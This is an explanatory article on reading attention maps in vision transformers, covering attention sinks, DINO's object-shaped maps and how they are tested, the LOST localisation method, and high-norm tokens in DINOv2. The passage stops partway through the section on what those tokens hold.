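# Reading attention maps in vision transformers

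## What an attention map of a vision transformer contains

A vision transformer is a neural network for images. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer the vectors exchange information through attention, which computes, for each vector, a set of weights over all of them. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and kept it as close as they could to the transformer that other researchers had built for text.

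An attention map is a picture of some of those weights. To make one, someone picks a vector, usually the one that stands for the whole image, and colours each patch of the photograph according to the weight that vector gives it. Many people read the result as a record of where the network was looking. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building a tool for plotting attention. One of them hoped that such plots would reveal a model "looking at the wrong thing, even if the result is correct". Whether a map can do that depends on what the weights measure, so we start with how the network computes them.

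### From pixels to tokens

An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, for a total of 196. In general, an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector whose length stays the same through all the layers. That length is 768 in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-Base and 1,024 in their ViT-Large. Researchers call such a vector a token, as they do the vectors for pieces of words in a text transformer. A patch token is the vector that represents one patch as it passes through the layers.

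The list of 196 vectors does not record where each patch was in the image, so the network adds a learned position embedding to each vector. It also puts one extra learned vector, the [CLS] token (short for "class"), at the front of the list, making 197 tokens in total. This token does not correspond to any patch and starts out identical for every image. By the last layer it has gathered information from the patches, and a classifier uses its final vector to predict the image's class.

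Smaller patches give a finer grid and more tokens. With 8-pixel patches, the same photograph becomes 784 patch tokens plus [CLS]. Some vision transformers omit [CLS] and average the patch tokens at the end, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues found to work about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate. These models have no [CLS] weights to draw, so anyone who wants a map has to choose another starting point.

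### Queries, keys, values and the formula

Each layer contains several attention heads that run side by side, 12 of them in ViT-Base. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token *j*, divides by the square root of *d* (the length of the key vectors), and converts the resulting scores, or logits, into weights with the softmax function:

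$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. This matters a good deal for reading maps because the softmax distributes the full weight even when no patch matches the query well.

The layer then joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix, and adds the result to the incoming token, an addition called a skip connection. The layer ends with a small two-layer network, the MLP, which processes each token separately and has its own skip connection. ViT-Base has 12 such layers and ViT-Large has 24.

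Because of the skip connections, attention only adds to what a token already holds. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the length of the vector arriving through the skip connection with the length of what the attention or MLP branch added to it. In the first half of the network, the skip connection dominated for [CLS], so that token changed little, while the branches added a lot to the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. An experiment by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, fits with this. They kept [CLS] separate from the patches for the first 11 layers of a 12-layer ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16-pixel patches), then added it in the last layer with the same starting value for every image. The model still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation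 images correctly, compared with 84.20% for the unmodified model. Most of the information needed for classification can therefore reach [CLS] in the last layer, which is a decent reason for drawing that layer's attention map.

One head's attention weights form a 197 by 197 matrix. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides this matrix into four regions: [CLS] to itself, [CLS] to patches, patches to [CLS], and patches to patches. The usual attention map shows only the second region, a single row of 196 numbers. ViT-Base computes about 5.6 million weights for one image across the 144 heads in its layers.

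### A bright patch can contribute little

The formula multiplies a weight by a value vector, but the map shows only the weight. Suppose [CLS] attends to three patches, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the value vectors have lengths 0.1, 1 and 1, the first patch has the largest weight but the shortest weighted vector, with a length of about 0.067 compared with 0.245 and 0.090 for the other two.

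| Patch | Logit | Weight (what the map draws) | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

The first patch is by far the brightest on the map but adds the shortest vector to the output. The second patch adds a vector more than three times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that real models behave like this. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the language model BERT and measured the length of each value vector after multiplying it by the output matrix and its attention weight. Earlier work had found that BERT gives remarkably large weights to the separator, a token that marks where one stretch of text ends and the next begins, so separators would be the brightest tokens in a heatmap. But their weighted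 vectors were short, which means they contributed little. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

Such tokens are now called attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little, and gives low-information background patches as the typical case in vision transformers.

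Length is still not the whole story, since vectors also have directions. Suppose that in the example above the first two value vectors point the same way and the third points the opposite way. The output then has length 0.067 + 0.245 − 0.090, or about 0.22, and the third patch has subtracted from it. A heatmap would show that patch in a faint glow, as though it had helped a little. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turn this into a measure. They take the part of each weighted value vector that lies along the output and divide it by the output's length:

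$$c_{ij} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here *o* is the output and *v* is the value after the output matrix. The contributions add up to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the example they are about 0.30, 1.11 and −0.41.

To test whether the extra terms matter, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by several measures in four language models, set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the models predicted text. If a ranking is good, removing its top tokens should quickly make predictions much worse. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector improved it, and including direction as well gave the best ranking at every removal rate. They did not remove attention sinks in the main comparison, so the result applies only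 to the other tokens.

Both papers studied text, but the same arithmetic applies to images because vision transformers use the same formula. One has to measure how often a large weight multiplies a short value vector in a given vision transformer.

### What a patch token holds by the last layer

An attention map shows each weight at the patch where the token began, and readers then infer that the network is using that part of the image. This inference is safe only as long as the token still describes its own patch, but every attention layer mixes in information from other tokens.

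The blending starts in the lowest layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far each head reaches across the image by averaging the distance between patches, weighted by attention. Some heads in the lowest layers already spanned most of the image, while others stayed close to the query patch. The distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. Raghu and colleagues examined which pixels could change the vector at the centre of the grid. About midway through the network, pixels from all over the image could change it, although the centre patch still strongly influenced its own token. They attributed that influence to the skip connections, which carry the original content forward.

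By the last layer, a patch token holds information from other parts of the image, so its position on the grid no longer determines what it contains. Researchers disagree about how much of the original location is lost. Raghu and colleagues compared tokens from the final block with patches of the input, using a score for how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Interior tokens still resembled their own patch most, while edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. This link to the original location was much weaker in a model trained to average its patch tokens instead of using a [CLS] token.

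Ghiasi and colleagues found the same locality in the inner layers of ViT-B/16 but not in the last one. They applied the classifier trained on [CLS], without retraining it, to individual patch tokens from the output. Its accuracy averaged 75.75% across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. A token that described only a patch of background could hardly yield the correct class that often, and they concluded that the last layer spreads roughly identical information to all tokens.

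The two findings are partly compatible, because a token can carry the identity of the whole image and still resemble its own patch more than any other. But Raghu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on individual patch tokens, and these did poorly in the [CLS]-trained model. They used ten examples per class and a model with larger patches, so the two sets of results are not comparable enough to show which is right.

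Much of this dispute matters less for the usual last-layer map. The last layer computes its keys and values from the tokens that enter it, so its own mixing doesn't change what [CLS] collects from a bright patch. According to Ghiasi and colleagues, those incoming tokens are still local. In a model like theirs, the square under a bright spot is therefore a reasonable first guess at what the token describes. It is still a guess, because the tokens have already exchanged information through eleven layers, and it is a worse one for the vectors that come *out* of the last layer.

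### The choices behind a published map

Two people can produce very different maps from the same network and photograph without either making a mistake, because each must choose a layer, a head or some average of heads, a query token, an input resolution, a colour scale and sometimes a threshold.

The choice of layer and head changes an attention map most. Li and colleagues describe some heads that attend to the same relative position whatever the image contains, for example always to the query patch itself. Other heads put weight only on patches that contain the target object. Averaging across heads mixes these two kinds. It also counts every head equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the layer's output, because each head's weights sum to one. Showing heads separately avoids the mixing, but the result then depends on which heads someone chooses to print.

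Two well-known sets of maps were made in very different ways. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the attention weights of ViT-L/16 across heads in every layer and multiplied the resulting matrices together, a procedure known as attention rollout. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained models without labels using a method called DINO and became known for maps that trace the outlines of objects. They drew the [CLS] weights of the last layer only and kept the heads separate. When they turned maps into masks to compare DINO with a supervised model, they showed the best head of each model. In a model with six heads per layer, a good mask from the best head shows that at least one head outlines the object, but not whether the other five do.

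Drawing a map also requires choosing a query token. The convention is to use [CLS], but every patch token has its own row of attention weights, and the map for a patch of sky can look very different from the map for a patch of dog.

Resolution limits the map's detail. At 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, the map has 196 weights for about 50,000 pixels, and smoothing between them can suggest contours that the weights do not contain. Caron and colleagues made their published visualisations by feeding 480-pixel images to a model with 8-pixel patches, which gave 3,601 tokens, and much of the sharpness of such maps comes from this finer grid.

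The colour scale of a heatmap can exaggerate or hide differences between attention weights. If all 196 patches received equal weight, each would get about 0.005. If the actual weights range from 0.0050 to 0.0052, a colour scale that stretches from the lowest value to the highest will still show a vivid pattern of red and blue, even though the head weights all the patches almost equally. If one patch has a weight of 0.3, the same kind of scale makes all the others dark and hides differences between them that may matter. Reporting each weight as a multiple of the uniform share, so that 1 means average, avoids both problems, but few heatmaps do this.

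A threshold turns the smooth map into a mask. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together hold 60% of the attention. In the three-patch example, this rule would keep only the first patch, because its weight of 0.665 already exceeds the cutoff, even though that patch contributed least.

### Three questions for one picture

An attention map shows where the attention weight goes for the layer, head and query that its maker chose, provided the colours do not mislead. Readers can see this without an experiment, but they cannot conclude anything about objects or predictions from where the weight goes.

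Another question is whether the map finds objects. Testing this ability, called localisation, requires outlines or boxes that people have drawn. A common score, which Caron and colleagues used, is the Jaccard similarity. It is the area that the mask and the human outline share, divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1.

To find out whether a model relies on the wrong part of an image, a researcher has to test whether the output depends on the patches that the map highlights. Testing this property, called faithfulness, requires changing the input or the network. Deletion tests hide patches in order of their brightness on the map and track the prediction. Li and colleagues instead set a head's entire attention matrix to zero and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. Their expert collaborators had noticed that removing an important head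 can greatly alter the output of its own layer but barely change the final prediction, because later heads compensate for the loss. A head's contribution within its layer therefore has to be measured separately from its influence on the prediction.

A map can be faithful to the model yet localise the object poorly, or the reverse. Ghiasi and colleagues masked out the main object in ImageNet photographs and found that vision transformers were better than convolutional networks at classifying what was left. If a model uses water and sky to recognise a boat, a faithful map has to highlight some water and sky, which lowers its score for overlap with the boat.

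All three questions come up in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on ten vision-language models. These models answer written questions about images. The attention studied runs from the words of the question to image tokens inside the language model. This differs from the [CLS] map of an image encoder, but people read it the same way. Zhang and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the uniform share of attention and lay outside the box around the object in question. They then edited the keys of these tokens so that the tokens no longer attracted weight, and left queries and values unchanged.

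In four of the models, the sinks had received between 29% and 77% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest. The most-attended image token almost never fell on the object before the edit, but did in 16% to 72% of cases afterwards, depending on the model. The map now located the object much better, yet accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Most of the freed attention had gone back to a token in the text. When Zhang and colleagues forced it onto the image instead, attention on the object rose by as much as 2.6 times, but the answers did not improve.

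An earlier paper on multimodal models, *See What You Are Told* (2025), had reached a similar result with a simpler method. Blocking attention from the text to the visual sink tokens had little effect on performance. The Gemma-4 models in the study by Zhang and colleagues are the exception, and their isolated bright spots are not safe to ignore. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited window of nearby tokens, and a few image tokens inside that window take most of the attention on the image. These tokens stand out on the map as other sinks do, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of those layers.

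## DINO's object-shaped attention maps

The attention maps of DINO (self-distillation with no labels) are the best-known example of maps that seem to pick out objects. In the pictures that Caron and colleagues published, heads in the last layer attend to a small flag in one photograph and partly hidden bushes in another, although no annotator had outlined either for the network. Caron and colleagues took the maps as evidence that the network contains explicit information about object boundaries. To support this, they compared the maps with human outlines, and DINO's maps matched far better than those from a network trained with labels. Other researchers have since found similar maps after quite different kinds of training, which makes the result more general than it first looked and also harder to explain.

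### Training by matching crops of a photograph

DINO trains two networks, a student and a teacher, with the same design but different weights. Each processes a different crop of the same photograph. In each, a small extra network turns the final [CLS] vector into 65,536 numbers, which a softmax converts into a probability distribution. Nobody assigns a meaning to the entries. Training adjusts the student to bring its distribution closer to the teacher's.

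The crops come in two sizes. Two global crops of 224 by 224 pixels typically cover more than half of the photograph each, and several local crops of 96 by 96 pixels cover less than half. The student processes all of them, the teacher only the global ones. With 16-pixel patches a local crop has just 36 patches, so the student may have to produce, from a dog's ear and some grass, the distribution that the teacher produced from most of the dog. Training minimises

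$$\sum_{x \in \{x_1^g,\, x_2^g\}} \; \sum_{x' \in V,\; x' \neq x} H\big(P_t(x),\, P_s(x')\big)$$

where *V* is the set of all crops, the two crops marked *g* are the global ones, *P* with subscript *t* or *s* is the distribution from the teacher or the student, and *H* is the cross-entropy, which falls as the student's distribution approaches the teacher's. With ten local crops this makes 22 comparisons per photograph. Each crop also gets its own random changes of colour and blur. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, traces the two-size cropping to an earlier method called SwAV. He describes the purpose of such altered views as making the vectors insensitive to style while they still discriminate by content.

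The teacher does not learn from this loss. After each step its weights move a little way towards the student's:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_s$$

The factor λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training, which makes the teacher a running average of past students. When Caron and colleagues instead used a plain copy of the student as the teacher, training failed. Accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, about the same as guessing, compared with 72.8% for the averaged teacher. They measured accuracy with nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar [CLS] vectors.

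Two networks can also agree by producing the same distribution for every image. DINO prevents this by adjusting the teacher's output in two opposing ways. It subtracts a running average to keep any single entry from dominating, and it uses a low softmax temperature to keep the distribution from becoming uniform.

The most important detail for the maps is that the loss applies only to [CLS]. Patch tokens have no target of their own, so their information can lower the loss only by reaching [CLS] through attention. This could explain why the maps are object-shaped. If the crops of a photograph mostly share its main object, a [CLS] token that gathers its information from that object will match best across crops. This explanation is plausible, but results from other training methods cast doubt on it.

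### The overlap test

Caron and colleagues tested the models on the validation photographs of PASCAL VOC12, a standard collection in which people have outlined the objects. They made masks from the last-layer [CLS] weights of each model's best head, thresholded at 60% of the attention. They scored the masks by Jaccard similarity, which is multiplied by 100 in the table below.

| Weights | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
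|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer with six heads per layer. If a mask and an outline each cover 100 patches, they share about 63 at a score of 45.9, compared with 43 at the supervised score and 36 at the random one. DINO's best head therefore falls well short of an exact match, but it does much better than the supervised model. The supervised ViT-S/8 scores only 1.9 points more than an untrained network. Smaller patches, which make the published pictures look crisp, did not improve the overlap.

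The paper's appendix repeats the ViT-S/16 scores but gives the threshold as 80% of the attention. One of the two thresholds is presumably a mistake, so anyone reproducing the test would have to try both.

The threshold also affects which kinds of maps can score well. For example, an object might cover 50 of the 196 patches in a grid. A head that puts 60% of its weight on 10 patches, all on the object, gets a mask of 10 patches and a score of 10/50, or 20%. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole image gets a mask of 118 patches. About 30 of these fall on the object by chance, so this head scores 30/138, or about 22%, which is higher than the head that focuses on the object. A low score can therefore mean that attention goes to the background or to a small part of the object, such as a face.

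The test compares attention maps with outlines that annotators drew around whole objects, not with records of where people looked, so it doesn't show whether the model's attention resembles human vision. If people look mainly at a face, an attention head that also focused there would score poorly.

Scoring only the best head weakens the claim. Finding that head requires human outlines, so the selection uses labels even though the training did not. Someone with a new photograph and no outline would not know which of the six heads to trust. Caron and colleagues do not say whether they fixed one head for the whole dataset or chose a new one for each image, and this can greatly affect the score. If two heads score 60 and 30 on one photograph and 30 and 60 on the next, either head alone averages 45, but choosing per photograph gives 60. Choosing per photograph helps when heads specialise in different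 objects and parts, as DINO's do. The comparison with the supervised model still holds if both had the same advantage, but only as a comparison of best cases.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a poor attention map may reveal little about what the network has learned. Caron and colleagues tracked objects through video by starting from their outlines in the first frame and matching each patch token to its nearest neighbours in earlier frames, without any further training. On a score that averages region overlap and contour accuracy, the supervised ViT-S/8 reached 66.0 and the DINO version 69.9. The supervised model's patch tokens could thus tell objects apart nearly as well as DINO's, although its last-layer [CLS] attention map was hardly better than random.

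### Similar maps from other training methods

Caron and colleagues did not claim that the effect was unique to DINO. In the appendix, they ran the overlap test on the same ViT-S/16 trained with three other label-free methods, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, pulls together the vectors of two crops from the same photograph and pushes apart those from different photographs. BYOL predicts the vector of an averaged network, much as DINO does. SwAV assigns crops to clusters and uses no averaged teacher.

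| Training of ViT-S/16 | Overlap score | Nearest-neighbour accuracy (separate comparison, 300 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 72.8% |
| DINO without local crops | 45.1 | 67.9% |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 | 62.0% |
| BYOL | 47.8 | 66.6% |
| SwAV | 46.8 | 64.7% |

All three alternatives scored slightly higher than DINO on map quality. The table has one number per method, so a difference of a point or two may mean little, but DINO clearly has no lead. It does lead in classification, where it beats MoCo-v2 by more than ten points.

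Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *Teaching Matters*, examining all 12 layers of six versions of ViT-B/16. Two were trained with explicit supervision, one on ImageNet labels and the other, CLIP, on image captions. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned by matching different views of a photograph, and MAE and BEiT by filling in hidden parts of an image. For the overlap test, Walmer and colleagues kept the 60% threshold but used outlines from PartImageNet, a dataset of objects and their parts, and reported the best of the 12 heads in each layer.

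MoCo, MAE and BEiT all produced maps comparable with DINO's. In all six networks, including the supervised ones, the overlap stopped rising between layers 3 and 6, so they separated objects from background fairly early. They diverged around the middle of the network, where the overlap fell sharply for the supervised model and CLIP. Walmer and colleagues averaged the maps of 5,000 images and found that the later layers of these two models put weight on a few scattered positions, in patterns that repeat across heads and layers and have no apparent spatial meaning.

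The 27.3 that Caron and colleagues reported for supervised training came from the last layer, where supervised maps are at their worst. A test at layer 5 would have shown a much smaller gap between supervised training and DINO. Even within the last layer, the result depends on the query. When Walmer and colleagues replaced the [CLS] weights with the average of the weights from all patch tokens, CLIP's overlap rose steeply in its final layer.

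The averaged maps also point to a weakness in the test. For DINO and MoCo, the late layers' maps averaged to a blob in the centre, which Walmer and colleagues attributed to photographers placing their subject in the middle. If objects tend to be there, a map can score well without responding to the image. Suppose an object fills the middle 10 by 10 patches of the grid. A fixed square of 8 by 8 patches in the centre would then score 64. Caron and colleagues used a random network as a baseline, which does not control for this. A fixed central blob would have been a better baseline. Centring cannot be the whole explanation, given the flag and the bushes, but the published scores don't show how many of the 45.9 points it accounts for.

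Recent work has reexamined whether object-shaped attention maps depend on DINO's method. Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026), in *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives*, use a contrastive method that generates extra non-matching examples designed to be hard to tell from the real match. The method uses neither local crops nor DINO's adjustments to the teacher's output, but its last-layer maps still pick out details such as a bear's head and claws. The researchers say it is unclear whether such maps require a teacher and student. The appendix by Caron and colleagues had largely answered this question five years earlier, since it covered MoCo-v2, which is also contrastive.

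Giakoumoglou and colleagues also describe their maps as sharper than those of comparable methods, but they support this with pictures, which can't be compared with an overlap score. Their numbers for the video task are more useful. Their ViT-S scored 44.3, ahead of two related methods at 42.2 and 41.3 and a DINO model they retrained, at 39.1. The original DINO, trained with local crops and a longer schedule, had scored 61.8. But leaving out the local crops had lowered the score of DINO's attention map by less than a point, so the training choices that improve the patch tokens may not be the ones that shape the map. The comparison only suggests this, because the two DINO models also differ in training length.

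### Object-shaped maps from training with labels

Networks trained with labels can also produce object-shaped maps. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, got such maps from a network called CRATE, which they trained on ordinary classification. CRATE differs from the standard vision transformer in two ways. Each attention head has one learned matrix instead of the usual three, so a token's query, key and value are all the same vector. In place of the MLP, CRATE has a step that rewrites each token using a small number of learned directions, with most entries set to zero. Both changes follow from an explicit mathematical objective of compressing the tokens into a few simple groups while keeping their description sparse.

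In a standard head, a bright patch can contribute little to the output. CRATE's single matrix makes this less likely because a patch's score is the dot product of its value vector with that of [CLS]. A patch with a very short value vector therefore scores near zero and cannot be the brightest spot unless all the others score zero or below.

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and a standard ViT on the same 14 million labelled images in 21,841 classes, using the same optimiser and number of steps. They also built the two intermediate designs so they could judge each change separately. All four models below are the small size and use 8-pixel patches.

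| Attention | Second part of the layer | Overlap score on PASCAL VOC12 |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | Sparse step | 23.9 |
| One matrix | MLP | 22.0 |
| Three matrices | Sparse step | 18.4 |
| Three matrices (standard ViT) | MLP | 14.1 |

Changing only the attention raised the score by 7.9 points, most of the total gain of 9.8. A DINO-trained ViT of the same size scored 27.0, so CRATE closed about three quarters of the gap between the standard supervised model and DINO. On a harder task, finding objects in the COCO photographs from the similarity of token vectors, average precision was 0.8 out of 100 with both changes and 0.2 or lower with only one.

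These overlap scores are much lower than the 44.7 that Caron and colleagues reported for the same kind of DINO model because the scoring differs. Yu and colleagues describe keeping the top 60% of the patches, whereas the original test kept the patches that together hold 60% of the attention. Their mask therefore always covers 60% of the image, so an object that fills a fifth of the image can score at most 20/60, or 33, even if the mask contains the whole object. They also used the outlines to choose the best head for each class of object. Their scores can be used to rank their own models but are not comparable with anyone else's.

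In the larger "Base" size, CRATE's advantage over the standard supervised ViT shrank to 4.4 points (23.6 against 19.2), mainly because the standard model improved. Yu and colleagues' claim that CRATE is the first supervised vision model in which segmentation emerges holds for late layers at most, because Walmer and colleagues had already measured overlap in the early layers of ordinary supervised networks.

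### Candidate explanations

The averaged teacher is the easiest explanation to rule out, because SwAV has none and its maps scored 46.8. Local crops are not the explanation either, since DINO scored 45.1 without them. These two comparisons, which used the same architecture and test, are the best-controlled evidence on the question. DINO's kind of training also doesn't guarantee clean maps. Its successor DINOv2 lost them, even though it keeps most of DINO's key ideas, according to Scardecchia.

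A more general version of the crop account is harder to dismiss. It says that object-shaped attention comes from matching different views of one photograph, because the main object is usually what those views share. DINO, MoCo, BYOL and SwAV all match views, but MAE and BEiT do not. MAE's [CLS] token is only a placeholder during training, with no loss applied to it, yet MAE's best head overlapped with objects about as well as DINO's. If that result holds, object-shaped attention can arise without an objective that trains [CLS] to represent the object. The result comes from a single study, which used the best of 12 heads and photographs in which the subject is often central, so it deserves less weight than the results on the teacher and the crops.

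Labels may affect attention maps by changing what the late layers do. Walmer and colleagues hypothesize that the later layers of supervised networks no longer process the layout of the scene but compute the final decision, so attention there no longer needs to follow objects. This fits the finding that the overlap drops in mid-network while the information about the class keeps improving. CRATE shows that training with labels does not always have this effect. The four-way comparison by Yu and colleagues is the only experiment here that changes one suspected cause at a time within supervised training, and it identifies the shared matrix as important in small models. It is still unclear why sharing the matrix matters so much.

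The training photographs may also explain the object-shaped maps, but this explanation is the least tested. DINO used no labels, but it learned from ImageNet, which people had assembled class by class. One object tends to dominate each ImageNet photograph, and a network trained on crowded street scenes might develop different attention heads. Caron and colleagues trained one DINO model on landmark photographs, but they reported only how well it retrieved similar images, not its attention maps.

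### Overlap and the network's output

The overlap test provides solid evidence about localisation. After several kinds of label-free training, at least one head in the last layer covers objects much better than any head of a comparable supervised network. Researchers have used DINO's maps and features to build methods, such as LOST, that find objects without annotation.

The test never changes the image or the network, so it cannot show whether the output depends on the patches under the mask. Comparisons between models also give reason for caution, because good overlap does not go with good predictions. Among the six networks that Walmer and colleagues tested, the supervised one had the best nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, at 83.8%, and one of the worst late-layer maps. MAE and DINO had comparable maps, but MAE's accuracy was 45.2% and DINO's was 76.1%. The Base version of CRATE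 produced better maps than the standard supervised ViT but classified fewer ImageNet images correctly after fine-tuning, 79.5% against 85.8%, although it is less than half the size.

Such comparisons cannot establish what happens inside any one network. That requires an intervention, such as a deletion test. With DINO, the experimenter must first decide what to measure, because the 65,536 outputs it was trained to produce don't correspond to named classes and its users discard them. The experimenter could reasonably measure the change in the [CLS] vector, the label from a nearest-neighbour vote, or the prediction of a classifier added later, but the same patch may not matter equally to each.

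## High-norm tokens and the registers added to absorb them

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that LOST, a method for finding objects without annotation, worked poorly with the patch tokens of DINOv2, only about as well as with supervised networks. This was surprising because LOST was built on DINO, and DINOv2, its 2023 successor, does better than DINO on dense tasks, which need a prediction for every part of an image, such as labelling each pixel or estimating depth. The paper traced the failure to a few patch tokens with extremely long vectors, which also appear as isolated bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on empty background.

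### How LOST finds an object

LOST draws one box around one object, using only the similarities between patches of a single photograph. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, represent each patch *p* by its key vector from the last attention layer, joined across heads. They connect two patches if the dot product of their vectors is zero or more, and count each patch's connections:

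$$a_{pq} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_p \cdot f_q \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad d_p = \sum_q a_{pq}$$

The patch with the fewest connections becomes the seed. This assumes that an object's patches resemble each other but not the background, and that the object covers less area than the background. Suppose an object fills 40 of 196 patches and the similarities fit this pattern perfectly. Each object patch then has 40 connections and each background patch has 156, so the seed falls on the object. If the object fills most of the photograph, the rule picks a background patch.

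One seed often matches only the most distinctive part of an object. LOST therefore takes the 100 patches with the fewest connections and adds those that resemble the original seed as more seeds. It then marks every patch whose dot products with all the seeds sum to zero or more, keeps the connected region around the original seed, and draws a box around it.

The usual score, CorLoc, is the percentage of photographs in which the box has a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with a human-drawn one. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, LOST with a DINO-trained ViT-S/16 scored 61.9. The score fell to 50.5 with value vectors instead of keys, and to 30.8 with queries. It was 16.9 with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

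Siméoni and colleagues also drew boxes from DINO's [CLS] attention map, using the 60% of patches with the largest weights. The best head scored 45.8, and the other five scored between 21.6 and 36.2. The same head was best on all three photo collections they tried. They also tried choosing, for each photograph, the box that agrees most with those of the other heads. This requires no human annotation and scored 46.1, about as well as the best fixed head. Boxes drawn from the keys in the same layer scored much higher than those from the attention map.

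The seed rule also makes LOST fragile, because a single background patch whose vector resembles few others can be chosen as the seed instead of an object patch. This is probably how a few odd tokens could ruin DINOv2's score even though its patch tokens were good on average.

### Where the long vectors appear

To find the odd tokens, Darcet and colleagues drew norm maps, which show the length of each patch token's output vector, for the 40-layer ViT-g, DINOv2's largest network. Most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but a separate group had much higher norms. The researchers set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it. That is about six of the 256 patch tokens for a 224-pixel photograph in this network.

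These high-norm tokens become distinct from the rest around layer 15. They appear only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues also compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest, from ViT-Large upwards.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports no high-norm tokens in DINO, but the DINO network it tested was a ViT-B/16, and DINOv2 has none at that size either. A much larger DINO network might have developed them too. Size is not the only factor, though, because the paper also reports artifacts in Base-sized versions of DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP that learns from captions. The scattered attention that Walmer and colleagues noticed in supervised networks and CLIP may well be the same phenomenon, but they measured attention, not norms.

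Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which parts of the training cause the artifacts. They found none in a ViT-Large trained with MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. They suggested that this is because MAE's loss applies only to individual patches and never requires a summary of the image. DINOv2 has artifacts despite being trained with both patch-level and image-level losses, so adding a patch-level loss does not prevent them.

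High-norm tokens tend to start out as patches that look like their surroundings. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours just after the network had turned the pixels into vectors, before any attention, and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or plain wall would be. These patches were also more common near the edges of the photograph, which the researchers attribute to people placing their subject in the centre.

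The location of high-norm tokens depends only partly on image content. In the official DINOv2 network, their positions across many photographs formed vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the code that shrinks the grid of position embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 during training. That code skipped a smoothing step, so some positions received larger updates than others. When they added the smoothing, the stripes disappeared but the high-norm tokens remained.

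A high-norm token does not necessarily produce a bright spot on an attention map, because the network rescales each token before computing its key. Darcet and colleagues compared norm maps with attention maps and found that the artifacts lay on high-norm tokens in DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. They showed this with images but did not count how many high-norm tokens receive unusual attention. In a DINOv2 ViT-L, the spots appeared in every head's map, although some heads attended to them more than others, so choosing a different head does not remove them.

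### What the high-norm tokens hold

Darcet and colleagues next used linear probes, simple models trained on frozen token vectors, to test what information the tokens hold. One probe predicted each token's original position in the grid. It was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones, with average distance errors of 0.79 and 5.09, respectively. Random guessing on a 16 by 16 grid would be right about 0.4% of the time, so the high-norm tokens had lost much, but not all, of their position information. Another probe reconstructed the pixels of the original patch, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

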